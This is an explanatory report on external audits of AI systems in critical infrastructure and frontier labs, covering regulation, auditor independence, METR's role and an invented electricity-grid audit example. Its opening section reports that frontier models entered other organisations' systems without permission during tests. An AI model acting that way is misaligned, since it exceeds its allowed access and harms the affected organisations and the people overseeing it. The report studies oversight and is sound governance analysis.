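# External audits of AI systems in high-stakes use, and the pressures that delay or shape them

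## What an external AI audit is and who can require one

In an external audit, people from outside an organisation examine it, or one of its systems, against stated criteria and report a conclusion. Outside auditors have examined company accounts since the nineteenth century, but external audits of artificial intelligence (AI) are much newer, and their rules are still unsettled. Part of the demand for them arises because electricity companies, hospitals and transport authorities now run AI systems whose failure could hurt people. The rest arises because the companies that build the most capable models, known as frontier models, have begun to report accidents of their own. In 2026 Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its models entered other organisations' systems without permission during tests, and Meta and OpenAI disclosed similar escapes, as Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six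 AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Assessing AI* (2025) warned that the terms auditing, evaluation, red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses), impact assessment and assurance are often used interchangeably and risk losing their meaning. This confusion means a company can promise one of these and deliver another.

### The parts of an audit

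Suppose an electricity company uses an AI system to reroute power when a line fails, and its regulator wants an outsider to check the system. The company is the auditee, the organisation under audit. More specifically, it is an operator, because it uses the system to provide a service. The firm that built the software is the developer, and the auditor may have to examine that firm too. The regulator, an insurer and a hospital that the company supplies will rely on the report. They need an auditor because most of them cannot inspect the system themselves.

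The auditor judges the system against criteria, which may be a law, a technical standard, a numerical threshold or a claim the company has made. For example, a criterion might be that control-room staff can cancel any of the system's commands within ten seconds. The auditor might gather evidence by reading logs and watching fifty drills. If staff needed more than ten seconds in four of the drills, the auditor finds that the company does not meet the criterion and gives those four drills as the reason in the report.

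The level of assurance is how much confidence the conclusion deserves, given the access, time and testing behind it. An auditor who watched fifty drills can offer more assurance than one who read the company's own summary of them, even if both reach the same conclusion. Financial auditors giving "reasonable" assurance state that the accounts are sound, while those giving "limited" assurance state only that they saw nothing to suggest otherwise. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes named assurance levels for outside audits of leading AI companies' safety and security practices.

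What an audit can establish depends largely on who wrote its criteria. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body of leading developers, describes third-party assessment as a way to confirm a developer's evaluations or claims about safety. An assessor with that brief can establish whether the company told the truth, but needs a criterion from outside the company to judge whether its precautions are good enough.

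### Evaluations, certificates, inspections and internal audits

A model evaluation measures what a model can do or tends to do. A tester might set a model a hundred practice break-ins and count the successes. The count becomes an audit finding only once someone has decided how many successes are too many. A model's score also doesn't establish how a finished system behaves in a particular agency or control room. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) tried a framework for assessing finished systems. They applied it to a tool that a public agency uses to allocate resources, and interviewed six experts about the framework. They report early evidence that it catches problems specific to the system under review.

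Some work called evaluation is really auditing, such as checking a company's account of its own risks. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, has reviewed several of Anthropic's published risk reports, and since October 2026 a METR team has had nearly the same access to Anthropic as an employee, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Anthropic is also bringing in embedded assessors (outsiders who work inside a company for a long period) from the consultancy Accenture, partly to verify that it keeps its safety commitments, which is also an audit task. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what embedded assessors may see or how they should report.

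Certification is a decision to issue a certificate stating that a product or organisation meets a standard, usually after an audit and for a limited time. AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents, leads to a certificate. *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026) describes a new offering that combines AIUC-1 with SOC 2, an accountant's examination of a company's security controls, and adds technical retesting every quarter. A SOC 2 examination produces a report that customers have to read, including any exceptions, whereas certification gives them a yes-or-no result.

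In a regulator's inspection, a public authority uses its own legal powers, and the organisation cannot refuse the inspection or choose the inspector. The European Commission has such powers over general-purpose AI models, which can serve many uses. In comments on draft rules for these powers, the Future of Life Institute (2026), a campaign group, describes access to a model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour) and to the computers that host it.

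Internal auditors, by contrast, work for the organisation they check. For example, a US defence law of December 2025 requires a team under the Defense Department's chief digital and AI officer to assess the department's major AI systems by 2028, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533 ("Artificial intelligence model assessment and oversight")* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws. The team may do this well, but its assessment is still internal because the team is part of the department.

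### What makes a setting high-stakes

A setting is high-stakes when a failure could kill or injure people, cut off an essential service, or cause irreversible damage. The stakes depend mostly on how a system is used. A forecasting program that misjudges demand in a staff canteen wastes food, but the same program could black out a district if a grid operator relied on it to balance supply. Frontier models are harder to classify this way because they can do harm before any operator has put them to use, as in the break-ins of 2026, which happened during testing.

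Critical infrastructure means services whose failure would seriously harm public safety, health or the economy, such as electricity, water, transport and communications. The legal definitions are broad. US law covers systems and assets whose loss would debilitate security, the economy or public health, and federal policy sorts them into sixteen sectors. The EU definition includes any asset, network or system that an essential service needs.

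The list that triggers duties under the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, is much narrower. Its entry on critical infrastructure covers only *safety components* used in running critical digital infrastructure, managing road traffic, and supplying water, gas, heating and electricity. A system that monitors water pressure to prevent an accident is a safety component. A program that decides when a water company should buy cheap power is probably not, even though the company depends on it.

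### What EU law requires

Before a high-risk AI system goes on sale in the EU, its provider (in most cases the developer) must complete a conformity assessment to show that the system meets the rules. The AI Act sets out two kinds. Under *internal control*, the provider checks its own quality management and technical documents against the Act, signs a declaration and applies the CE mark, all without outside involvement. Under the other, a notified body, which is an outside organisation that a member state has designated, examines the quality management and the documents, may demand further tests, and issues a certificate if satisfied. It then returns for periodic audits.

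Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses in eight areas, including critical infrastructure, education, employment, law enforcement and migration. For seven of the eight, Article 43 requires only internal control, which means the provider assesses its own system without a notified body. The developer of an AI safety component for a power grid, a water network or a road-traffic system therefore certifies its own work. Biometric systems, such as those that recognise faces at a distance, need a notified body unless the provider has fully applied the EU's harmonised technical standards and chooses to assess itself.

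The EU amended the Act in 2026, mainly to postpone the high-risk rules. The Commission's proposal for those amendments kept self-assessment in these seven areas. The Commission can later require assessment by notified bodies in any of them without a new law.

AI inside a regulated product is instead assessed under the law for that product. Medical device law, for instance, generally requires a notified body to assess AI in devices of more than minimal risk. The think tank interface relies on this tradition in a position statement, where it reasonably asks why general-purpose models should escape outside assessment when syringes and boilers do not. But the statement goes too far when it says the EU requires external assessment in all safety-critical industries, since the AI Act requires none for a grid's safety component.

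Other EU laws do require outside audits, though with different criteria. The Digital Services Act requires very large online platforms to undergo an independent audit every year. Under the NIS2 directive on cybersecurity, national authorities can order security audits of energy, water and transport companies, and may have an independent body carry them out. Auditors could therefore test a water company's passwords and backups thoroughly without checking whether its AI system misreads a pressure sensor. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models can choose to sign a code of practice under the AI Act that calls for independent outside evaluators, with exceptions.

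### Regulators, states and cities in the United States

The United States has no general AI law like the EU's AI Act, so most requirements come from sector regulators, whose methods differ widely. Regional bodies audit the larger grid companies against mandatory reliability and cybersecurity standards. These audits are external, but their criteria concern the security and reliability of the network, so the auditors may never assess an AI system's judgement. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many AI medical devices before sale, but this is a regulator's review, not an external audit in the sense used here. Car makers certify their own vehicles against federal safety standards, most of which predate automated driving.

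States have concentrated on frontier developers. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, lets companies design their own risk management but requires them to disclose evidence for it, and gives government bodies the means to verify their claims. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), adds that the act has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. Under SB 53, a large developer must disclose the extent to which it used outside assessors, but does not have to use any. The report concludes that California will have to strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem". The law will be weak if there are too few assessors to verify companies' claims. New York City has required independent bias audits of automated hiring tools since 2023.

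More audit requirements may follow. Whitford (2026) reported in August that state and federal lawmakers were proposing third-party auditors for advanced models, and two California legislators have announced joint work on standards for independent assessment, according to MLex's *California lawmakers proposing third-party assessments of AI systems*. The proposals describe more than one kind of institution. In *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, the Center for Democracy and Technology distinguishes audits of particular uses, private verification bodies that certify models, a single testing organisation, government approval before release, and assessors embedded in companies. Only some of these would be external audits, and a law that required "third-party assessment" without defining it could mean any of them.

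### Customers and insurers

A buyer can require an audit by contract even where no law does. Cloud companies that want to sell to US federal agencies have long needed a security assessment under the FedRAMP programme, usually by an accredited outside assessor. Private customers similarly ask their suppliers for SOC 2 reports. A hospital or railway could require an audit of an AI system in its purchase contract, with criteria that fit the actual use, which would achieve more than most of the laws above. But a small water company that buys from a large developer may lack the bargaining power to do this, and may have to accept whatever report the developer already has.

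Insurers can refuse to cover an AI system, or charge more to cover it, until an external auditor has checked it. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company takes this approach, combining its AIUC-1 standard with audits and insurance. However, an insurer's interest is narrower than the public's because it is limited to the losses the insurer would have to pay for. A blackout, for example, harms many people who have no claim against the policy.

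### The White House accord

The White House's *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* (2023) records that several frontier developers also committed in 2023 to internal and external red-teaming, in which testers attack a model. The developers intended to continue this until regulation covered the same ground, but the commitment included no criteria.

The newer pledge is closer to an audit. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI, and the text itself is titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". It provides for four layers of control: internal controls on each company's models, an internal team to check them, an outside check, and an independent board committee to receive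 the reports. For the outside check, each company is to work with an "independent external auditor or evaluator", who assesses whether "the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended", according to Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026).

Two phrases in that pledge give companies a lot of leeway. "Auditor or evaluator" lets a company choose between professions with different habits and standards. "As intended" refers to the company's own intentions, so a company with modest controls that work could pass. Desai, whose firm sells AI assurance and would gain from stricter rules, correctly points out that the signatories also did not define who is qualified or what independence requires.

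The accord is voluntary. Duball notes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no means of enforcing it. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that Trump called it "morally binding" and spoke of companies that "have to self-police". The signatories acknowledged that it may make sense to turn the steps into law over time.

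In early December the companies agreed on the dates listed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). Each company is to hire an external auditor by December 31, 2026, and to have minimum internal standards for its technical safety controls by January 31, 2027. An auditor could therefore start work a month before those standards exist. The companies set no deadline for the auditor to finish.

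The opinion piece *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, in Tech Policy Press, contrasts AI with medicines, which drug companies must put through clinical trials under an FDA framework, and says AI has no equivalent safeguard. That is too sweeping for AI in medical devices, but much closer to the truth for frontier models and much of infrastructure. An AI safety component for a city's water supply can reach the EU market on its provider's signature alone, and no general federal rule requires an American utility that installs a comparable system to have an outsider audit it. Many high-stakes AI systems therefore face no compulsory outside audit, and when one happens, it is often because the auditee or a customer with enough leverage wanted it.

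## Choosing and paying the auditor

An organisation that volunteers for an audit usually chooses and pays the auditor. Each company that signed the White House accord, for instance, will hire its own. Even where EU law requires an outside audit, it mostly lets the audited organisation choose the auditor. A provider whose AI system needs assessment by a notified body can normally choose which one, and a very large online platform selects and pays its own audit firm. The auditor's income then depends on the organisation it is judging.

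### Who hires and who pays

A railway that chooses and pays its own auditor can hire a firm that already knows its signalling software, agree a price and have people on site within weeks, at no cost to taxpayers. But a firm hoping for next year's contract has a reason to be lenient. The EU's Digital Services Act limits this problem by forbidding fees that depend on the audit's result and excluding firms that have recently sold related services to the platform being audited. Auditors still have an incentive to please the platform if they want to be rehired.

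A pool would weaken that link, because auditees would pay into a fund and a third party would assign the auditors and pay them from it. Brundage and colleagues list several versions, including a fund run by a regulator, a levy on the whole industry, and payment by insurers or by business customers in high-stakes sectors. They see particular promise in insurers, who pay for accidents and so want an accurate estimate of the risk. They don't recommend any version, because the evidence is so thin. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic is paying Accenture for its embedded evaluators, and said in the same announcement that pooled or government funding would be better. A pool is slower, though, because someone has to collect the money, set the fees and match auditors to systems, and the assigned auditor may have to learn the software from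 scratch.

A regulator or public audit office can also do the audit itself. Its inspectors don't need repeat business, and they can use legal powers to get access. They still face pressure, since a minister who has championed an AI system may not welcome a bad report on it. The bigger difficulty is hiring enough people with the right skills on public salaries.

A non-profit can audit AI systems without charging the auditee, so it has no fee to lose. Its mission may also attract specialists who would not join an accounting firm. But it can do only as much work as its donors will fund, and the auditee can usually end the arrangement at any time.

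*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) examines how nine audit regimes outside AI, most of them American, divide work between public and private auditors. The regimes cover airliners, radio equipment, medical software, company accounts, financial securities, large online platforms, and cybersecurity at nuclear plants, power networks and government contractors. The paper scores each regime on how severe and uncertain its risks are, how much it costs to verify a safety claim, how sensitive the information is, and how far a few firms dominate the market. It then compares these scores with the share of auditing that public bodies do.

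Public bodies do more of the auditing where the scores are high, as in aviation and nuclear cybersecurity. Radio equipment scores low, so private firms collect and judge the evidence and the public body only checks the firms. There are a great many devices, and a faulty one does little harm.

For frontier AI, Stein and colleagues recommend that public bodies or their appointed specialists run the tests that concern critical risks and need access to a model's inner workings. Private auditors under public supervision could examine a developer's management and security and run standard benchmarks. In a jurisdiction the size of the United States, the public body would need hundreds of staff, and a single threat might occupy up to a dozen auditors. The recommendations cover only developers, because the researchers left out audits of finished products such as a grid controller. They compared how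 governments have divided the work in nine regimes but did not measure how well any of the regimes works, so a different division might catch more faults.

### When leniency pays

A simple calculation shows why the source of the money matters. An auditor who cares only about income gains from a lenient report when:

*chance of losing the client × value of future fees > chance of detection × penalty*

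In a hypothetical case, an audit firm finds a serious fault in a power company's AI system. If the firm reports the fault, there is a 50% chance that the company will switch auditors and the firm will lose $2 million in future fees, so reporting costs it $1 million on average. If the firm hides the fault and someone finds out, it loses $10 million in fines and other business. Reporting is cheaper only if the chance of detection exceeds 10%, because 10% of $10 million is $1 million. If the penalty were only $2 million, the chance would have to exceed 50%.

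A regulator can make leniency less attractive with more frequent checks or heavier penalties. Random assignment instead reduces what the auditor gains from leniency. If a third party chooses the auditor, the client cannot punish an unfavourable report by going elsewhere, so that gain falls to zero and even a small chance of detection is enough to make honesty the better choice. In practice, the auditor may still have something to gain, for example if it hopes to sell the client consulting work or the client offers a bribe.

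### The Gujarat experiment

The best test of these ideas comes from Gujarat, in western India, where Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's pollution regulator (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). A court had required outside audits of heavily polluting plants there since 1996, and the plants hired and paid their own auditors.

The scheme had strong safeguards on paper. Audit teams had to renew their certification every two years, a firm could audit the same plant for only three years running, and an auditor could lose its licence for filing a false report. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while the work for a typical textile plant cost roughly 40,000, so many auditors could not have been taking all the required measurements.

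The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. The researchers randomly placed 233 plants in a new system and left the other 240 under the old one. In the new system, they assigned each plant an auditor at random and paid that auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Engineers from independent colleges repeated 20% of the auditors' readings without warning, typically within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the researchers also tied pay to accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

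To test whether auditors under the old system had reported honestly, the researchers also sent engineers to re-check a sample of the plants they had audited. For particulate matter (dust and soot) from boilers, auditors had reported only 7% of plants over the legal limit, but the engineers found 59% over it. Auditors had reported 73% of plants at between 75% and 100% of the limit, but the engineers found only 19% in that range. Many auditors seem to have chosen readings low enough to comply but not low enough to arouse suspicion.

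Across all pollutants, 29% of auditors' readings under the old system falsely showed that a plant was within the limit. The new system cut the rate of false reports by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firm reported compliance 18 points less often at plants in the new one, so the improvement was not due to better firms joining it.

About six months after the last audits, plants in the new system also polluted less than the others, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the usual spread between readings. Capping the most extreme readings reduces the difference to between 0.11 and 0.14. Nearly all of the fall was in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed.

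The way the regulator penalized plants probably explains this. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70% of cases where a plant exceeded the limit more than tenfold, but in under 10% of cases where a plant exceeded it by less than half. Honest reports led plants to clean up where a heavy penalty was likely.

The researchers introduced the changes together, so the experiment cannot show how much each contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another, because auditors could still win clients by being lenient if they were not randomly assigned, and could take the higher fee and still invent readings if nobody re-checked their work. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy pay began, which is some separate evidence that it helped, but this comparison was not randomised. The researchers estimate a cost of about $1,300 per plant and a benefit of about $7,300,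 but call these figures far from definitive. They also warn that the gains might shrink over time if the re-checkers began to collude with auditors.

### Bias in honest auditors

Even auditors who mean to be honest can favour a client. *Why Good Accountants Do Bad Audits* (Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore, 2002) describes an experiment in which 139 professional auditors judged five ambiguous accounting cases. Half imagined that the company had hired them, and the other half that an outside party had. Those who imagined working for the company were on average 30% more likely to conclude that its accounts followed the rules. Imagining a client was enough to shift their judgement, even though no fee was at stake.

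These were short written cases, and the effect could be much larger or smaller in a real audit. But AI audits leave plenty of room for this kind of bias because the evidence is often ambiguous. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that much of the unpublished evidence its staff saw had several plausible interpretations. Penalties may do little about a bias that auditors don't notice in themselves. Changing who hires the auditor addresses the cause more directly, and the Gujarat results suggest that auditors' loyalties respond to such changes.

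Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016) found a similar pattern outside the laboratory in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, an analysis of nearly 17,000 audits of working conditions at supplier factories. Auditors reported fewer violations when the factory paid for the audit. They also reported fewer when a team member had audited the factory before, when the team had less experience or training, and when all its members were men. The researchers did not assign auditors or payment at random, so some of these gaps may reflect differences between the factories. Still, the finding about repeat visits raises a concern about embedded assessors, who are useful partly because they stay long enough to know the company well.

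### How far this applies to AI

None of this research studied an AI operator or developer. Duflo and colleagues think the conflict of interest exists in every market for outside audits. It should carry over easily to AI, since an AI auditor who depends on a client for future work is in much the same position as one in Gujarat, but the remedy is harder to transfer.

Re-checks worked in Gujarat because a second team could put the same instrument in the same chimney and compare the result with a legal limit. Some audits of operators could be re-checked in a similar way, for example by having a second team repeat a control-room drill. For the gravest risks from frontier models, there may be no comparable test to repeat. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that no settled methods exist for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to escape human control.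 Two honest teams could therefore reach different answers, and a regulator could not tell from the disagreement alone whether either had been lenient.

The shortage of auditors is another obstacle. In the first year of the Gujarat experiment, 42 audit firms worked at the plants in the sample. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people worldwide work full-time on outside safety evaluations of frontier AI, mostly in a handful of non-profits and government institutes. A lottery among so few could easily assign specialists in biological weapons to test a model's hacking capabilities. Stein and colleagues suggest a pool, funded by public budgets and industry fees, whose administrator appoints auditors by expertise. This would protect less than a lottery, but the auditee still wouldn't choose its auditor.

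An AI auditor may also need months to learn how a company works, whereas an auditor in Gujarat spent about one day at a plant in each of three seasons. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than one year where learning a client's business is expensive. Perhaps the biggest difference is that the dirtiest plants in Gujarat cleaned up under the threat of closure, while few AI companies face a regulator that would respond to a bad audit so severely.

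### METR's funding and ties

METR avoids the most obvious conflict of interest by taking no fee. Its summary of a September evaluation of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 describes the agreement as unpaid (METR, 2026). METR also took no payment for its autumn assessment of Anthropic, but it accepted free tokens (credits for running the company's models). It used them mostly for data analysis, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

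Whether such credits compromise an evaluator depends partly on who controls them. Anthropic states that its evaluators should hold no equity in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Free credits are hard to reconcile with the second condition. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) judge control by whether the provider can withdraw a resource. They treat a philanthropic grant as belonging to the evaluator for the funded period, but credits from an AI company as only partly under the evaluator's control. In the twelve AI evaluation projects they studied in Africa, evaluators who designed their own tests but did not control the computing, funding or model access behind them had at most partial independence. The sample is small, and its evaluators had far fewer resources than METR, but their dependence is similar in kind.

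METR has no fees to lose, but it could lose its access, and without access it could not do this work. The left-hand side of the earlier calculation may therefore be large. Brundage and colleagues, three of whom are METR employees, acknowledge that evaluators may feel pressure to avoid findings that would endanger their access to future models. The right-hand side is small because no authority licenses METR or could fine it for a lenient report.

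In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) answers with a flat no. The article quotes METR's disclosure that "some METR staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies" and that METR works from Constellation, a shared research centre that also hosts staff from AI labs. Gyges thinks accountants with such ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges also argues that free tokens are worth money whatever METR uses them for, and that an organisation of about 35 people cannot monitor a company of thousands. Unlike a bank supervisor, METR has no legal powers, and Anthropic can ask it to leave.

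Gyges traces some of METR's funding back to Anthropic as well. The main funders of Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic organisation, are investors in Anthropic. Coefficient Giving supported the research centre from which METR split off, and it funded a programme at the RAND Corporation that later gave METR $10 million. Gyges suspects that everyone involved understood that the RAND money would go to METR, but admits having no proof.

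The points about staffing and revocable access are the strongest, because they hold even if everyone at METR is fair. METR's assessment in the autumn took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff eleven weeks, which is enough to study one question in depth but not to supervise a company. The funding argument is weaker, because it relies on several intermediaries and a guess about their intentions. METR itself disclosed the social ties, and they do not show that it has softened a finding. METR also told readers that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. An evaluator anxious to please Anthropic might have left out that fact.

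METR had described its role more modestly before this criticism appeared. According to *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR did not mean to claim that it had audited anything or was providing meaningful oversight. Its early work on GPT-4 and Claude consisted of informal pilots. Its priority was to develop the science of evaluation so that governments, companies or other auditors could use the methods.

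METR's earlier disclaimer is a fair answer to anyone who accuses it of posing as a regulator, and it shifts some of the blame to companies that overstate METR's work. But METR's position has changed since the pilots. When Anthropic announced METR's new access in October 2026, it mentioned its own pledge under the White House accord in the same passage. If Anthropic keeps that pledge through METR's work, people will rely on the work as they would on an audit, and the disclaimer won't protect them.

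### Who audits the auditors

Accreditation is the usual way to check auditors themselves. An accreditation body examines an audit firm's competence and impartiality, and can withdraw its approval if the firm falls short. For AI, the main international standard is ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025. It sets requirements for firms that certify AI management systems, meaning the policies and procedures an organisation uses to govern its AI. The organisation has to meet a companion standard, ISO/IEC 42001. A hospital could therefore hire an accredited firm to certify its procedures for approving and reviewing AI tools. The certificate would not establish that a particular tool reads scans correctly, and the firm might not have the skills to find out.

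Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation programme for frontier AI auditors with several tiers and separate endorsements for specialist fields, which would make it easier to see what each firm is qualified to test. They also propose that auditors disclose their financial relationships, that standard contract terms stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, and that people observe a waiting period before moving between auditors and AI companies.

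The paper proposes a non-profit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the US Congress created in 2002 after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies. The board decides which firms may audit public companies, inspects their work and can fine them. The AI version could revoke an auditor's accreditation, and the government would have the final say over its standards. Some of the paper's authors work for organisations that such a body might oversee, so they have an interest in how strict it would be.

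The accounting board makes it more likely that a bad auditor is caught and punished, but American companies still pay the firms that audit them. Duflo and colleagues recall that three former heads of the US securities regulator argued for compulsory rotation of auditors when Congress was drafting the 2002 law, but that Congress left it out.

The Gujarat results are a warning against relying on accreditation alone. Auditors there already needed a certificate and could lose it, yet 29% of their readings at plants under the old system falsely showed compliance. An AI oversight body would have to repeat a sample of audits, which takes money, access to the audited organizations and skilled staff. Many people with those skills now work for the evaluators it would be checking.

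## Deciding what to audit in a critical infrastructure system

An independent, well-funded auditor can still produce a misleading report by examining the wrong thing. Two Boeing 737 MAX 8 aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after flight-control software acted on false sensor readings and repeatedly pushed the nose down. The software was doing what Boeing had designed it to do, so an auditor who tested only the software against its specification might have passed it. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) attributes the crashes mainly to failures of integration, meaning how a system's parts and people work together. Boeing updated the control software without adequate review, and the pilots lacked training in how to counter its errors.

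### The whole system

An auditor of an AI system in a power grid or a waterworks has to examine the model together with the sensors, software, staff and management around it, because a fault in any of those could cause a blackout even if the model stays accurate. The model works from sensor readings, which may be wrong or late. Other software turns its output into an alarm or a suggestion on a screen, and a member of staff decides what to do about it. If the model fails, older automation or a person has to take over. The organisation that runs the system decides how many people are on shift, how they train and when to install the vendor's updates.

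In *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), the US cybersecurity agency CISA and eight partner agencies advise infrastructure operators on using AI with operational technology, the equipment and software that control physical processes. They warn that false alarms from an AI system can distract staff into making mistakes, and that people who rely on the system may forget how to run the equipment by hand. A benchmark of the model would detect neither problem. The agencies also want operators to set thresholds at which control returns to non-AI systems.

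Some dangers come from outside the operator. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky point out in *Load-Bearing* (2026) that AI depends on the same infrastructure it helps to run, because data centres need electricity, water and telecommunications. A grid company's AI system could therefore fail during a blackout, when its staff most need it. A supplier can also withdraw a model. Davis and colleagues describe an Argentine financial start-up, Belo, that lost access to Anthropic's Claude without warning and whose only recourse was an online form.

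Brundage and colleagues make a similar argument about frontier developers. They use "abstraction errors" to mean judging one component in isolation and treating the result as an assessment of the whole. They think an audit of a developer should cover its computing hardware and management as well as its models.

Few published audits look at whole systems. Davis and colleagues screened 4,259 documents and found only 58 about audits that examine how an AI system's parts fit together, or how the system fits with its surroundings or with other AI systems. Of these, 38 (65.5%) only proposed or theorised about an approach rather than applying an existing one. Over a third concerned healthcare and about 5% transport. Fewer than 5% referred to an established standard or certification. Only four works assessed oversight, which covers who has authority over the system's decisions and whether they exercise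 it.

Davis and colleagues report in their review that most audits had no outside auditor and that nearly 75% took an internal approach. That figure is rough because over half of the works did not specify who the auditor was, and the review gives no exact count of audits with an outside auditor. The researchers searched mainly academic databases, in November 2024, so they would have missed audits that companies commissioned privately and anything published since.

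An audit that claims to cover a system may measure only the model. Davis and colleagues give the example of a study of AI systems that classify melanomas, a type of skin cancer. The study measured how often the models were right, but not what doctors do with the answers.

### An invented example

Norvale Electric is an invented company that runs a region's electricity network. Its control-room staff open and close switches to route power around faults and to isolate lines that crews are repairing. Norvale has bought an AI adviser that recommends which switches to operate. The adviser can't operate them itself, so a staff member accepts or rejects each recommendation.

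Real control rooms are moving in this direction. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a white paper from the Texas grid operator, describes tools that give control-room staff recommendations in real time. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI, 2026) offers an assistant that picks out critical alarms and answers plain-English questions about them.

Norvale and its auditor first describe which substations the adviser will cover, the weather and demand it must handle, the minimum number of staff on shift, and the model version. Brundage and colleagues recommend that audit findings state such conditions and lapse once they no longer hold. If Norvale installed a new version, at least some of the findings would need to be rechecked.

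Next they list the hazards, with help from people who do the work. A bad recommendation could overload a transformer, or send power into a line that a repair crew is touching. The adviser might rely on a frozen sensor. Staff might accept bad advice during a storm because the last five hundred recommendations were good. The adviser might also stop working.

They then turn each hazard into a claim that a test could prove false. "The adviser is reliable" is no use, because people could argue forever about what would disprove it. Norvale's four claims are more specific:

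| Hazard | Claim and threshold | What counts as failure |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe advice | No more than 1 in 1,000 recommendations would overload equipment, and none would send power into a line under repair. | A higher rate of overloads, or a single recommendation that endangers a repair crew |
| Faulty sensors | When a sensor freezes, drops out or contradicts its neighbours, the adviser withdraws its advice for the affected lines within 5 seconds in at least 99% of cases. | Late or missing withdrawals in more than 1% of cases |
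| Staff who accept bad advice | In unannounced drills, staff reject at least 95% of unsafe recommendations before acting on them, and accept at least 90% of sound ones. | Either rate falls below its threshold |
| Loss of the adviser | Staff return to manual procedures within 2 minutes, and then restore power no more than 10% more slowly than teams that never use the adviser. | Staff miss either limit |

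The third claim has two parts because staff who rejected everything would catch all the bad advice but make the adviser useless. In a storm, rejecting a good recommendation could leave a hospital without power for longer. Staff also need real authority to refuse. If managers demand an explanation for every rejection and none for an acceptance, staff will soon stop rejecting recommendations. The auditor should therefore read the control-room rules as well as watch the drills.

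### Where the thresholds come from

A threshold should follow from how much harm Norvale and its regulator are willing to accept. The expected number of unsafe actions in a year is:

*recommendations × share that are unsafe × share of unsafe ones that staff accept*

Suppose the adviser makes 20,000 recommendations a year and its overload rate is at the limit of 1 in 1,000. Then 20 recommendations are unsafe. If staff reject 95% of those, one gets through, but if they reject only 60%, eight do. An auditor who tested only the model would report the same error rate in both cases.

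This calculation assumes that staff are equally good at spotting every kind of error, which is unlikely. Suppose half of the 20 unsafe recommendations come from faulty sensors. Staff see the same false readings on their own screens, so they might reject only half of those. Five would then get through, plus an average of 0.5 from the other ten, for a total of 5.5 a year. Auditors therefore have good reason to test the adviser's response to faulty sensors separately.

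Unsafe advice would also be rare in practice. If Norvale has 25 control-room staff, each would see fewer than one unsafe recommendation a year on average. Drills in which every fifth recommendation is wrong would probably make staff look more alert than they are on an ordinary night shift. The auditor needs drills that resemble real work, and enough of them to make the percentages statistically reliable.

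It's easy to set audit criteria badly. The CISA guidance includes a fictional assessment of an AI system that predicts when a generator will need repair. The assessment sets precise business targets of 25% less downtime, 15% lower maintenance costs and 10% better equipment effectiveness, but its safety requirement for false alarms is only that they should be "rare". The one risk it names is that the company might replace equipment too early. It doesn't list as a risk that the system could miss a fault and the generator could break down. The agencies meant this as a short illustration, but an auditor who used it as a set of criteria would measure the savings much more carefully than the dangers.

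The auditee shouldn't make the final decision on any of this. Brundage and colleagues argue that auditors should be able to define metrics and criteria, rather than only validate an approach the company has already chosen. For Norvale, the regulator could set the acceptable level of harm and the auditor could check that the thresholds follow from it. Everyone should agree on the numbers before testing starts, because a company that has seen a result of 93% can easily argue that 90% is good enough.

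### The safety case

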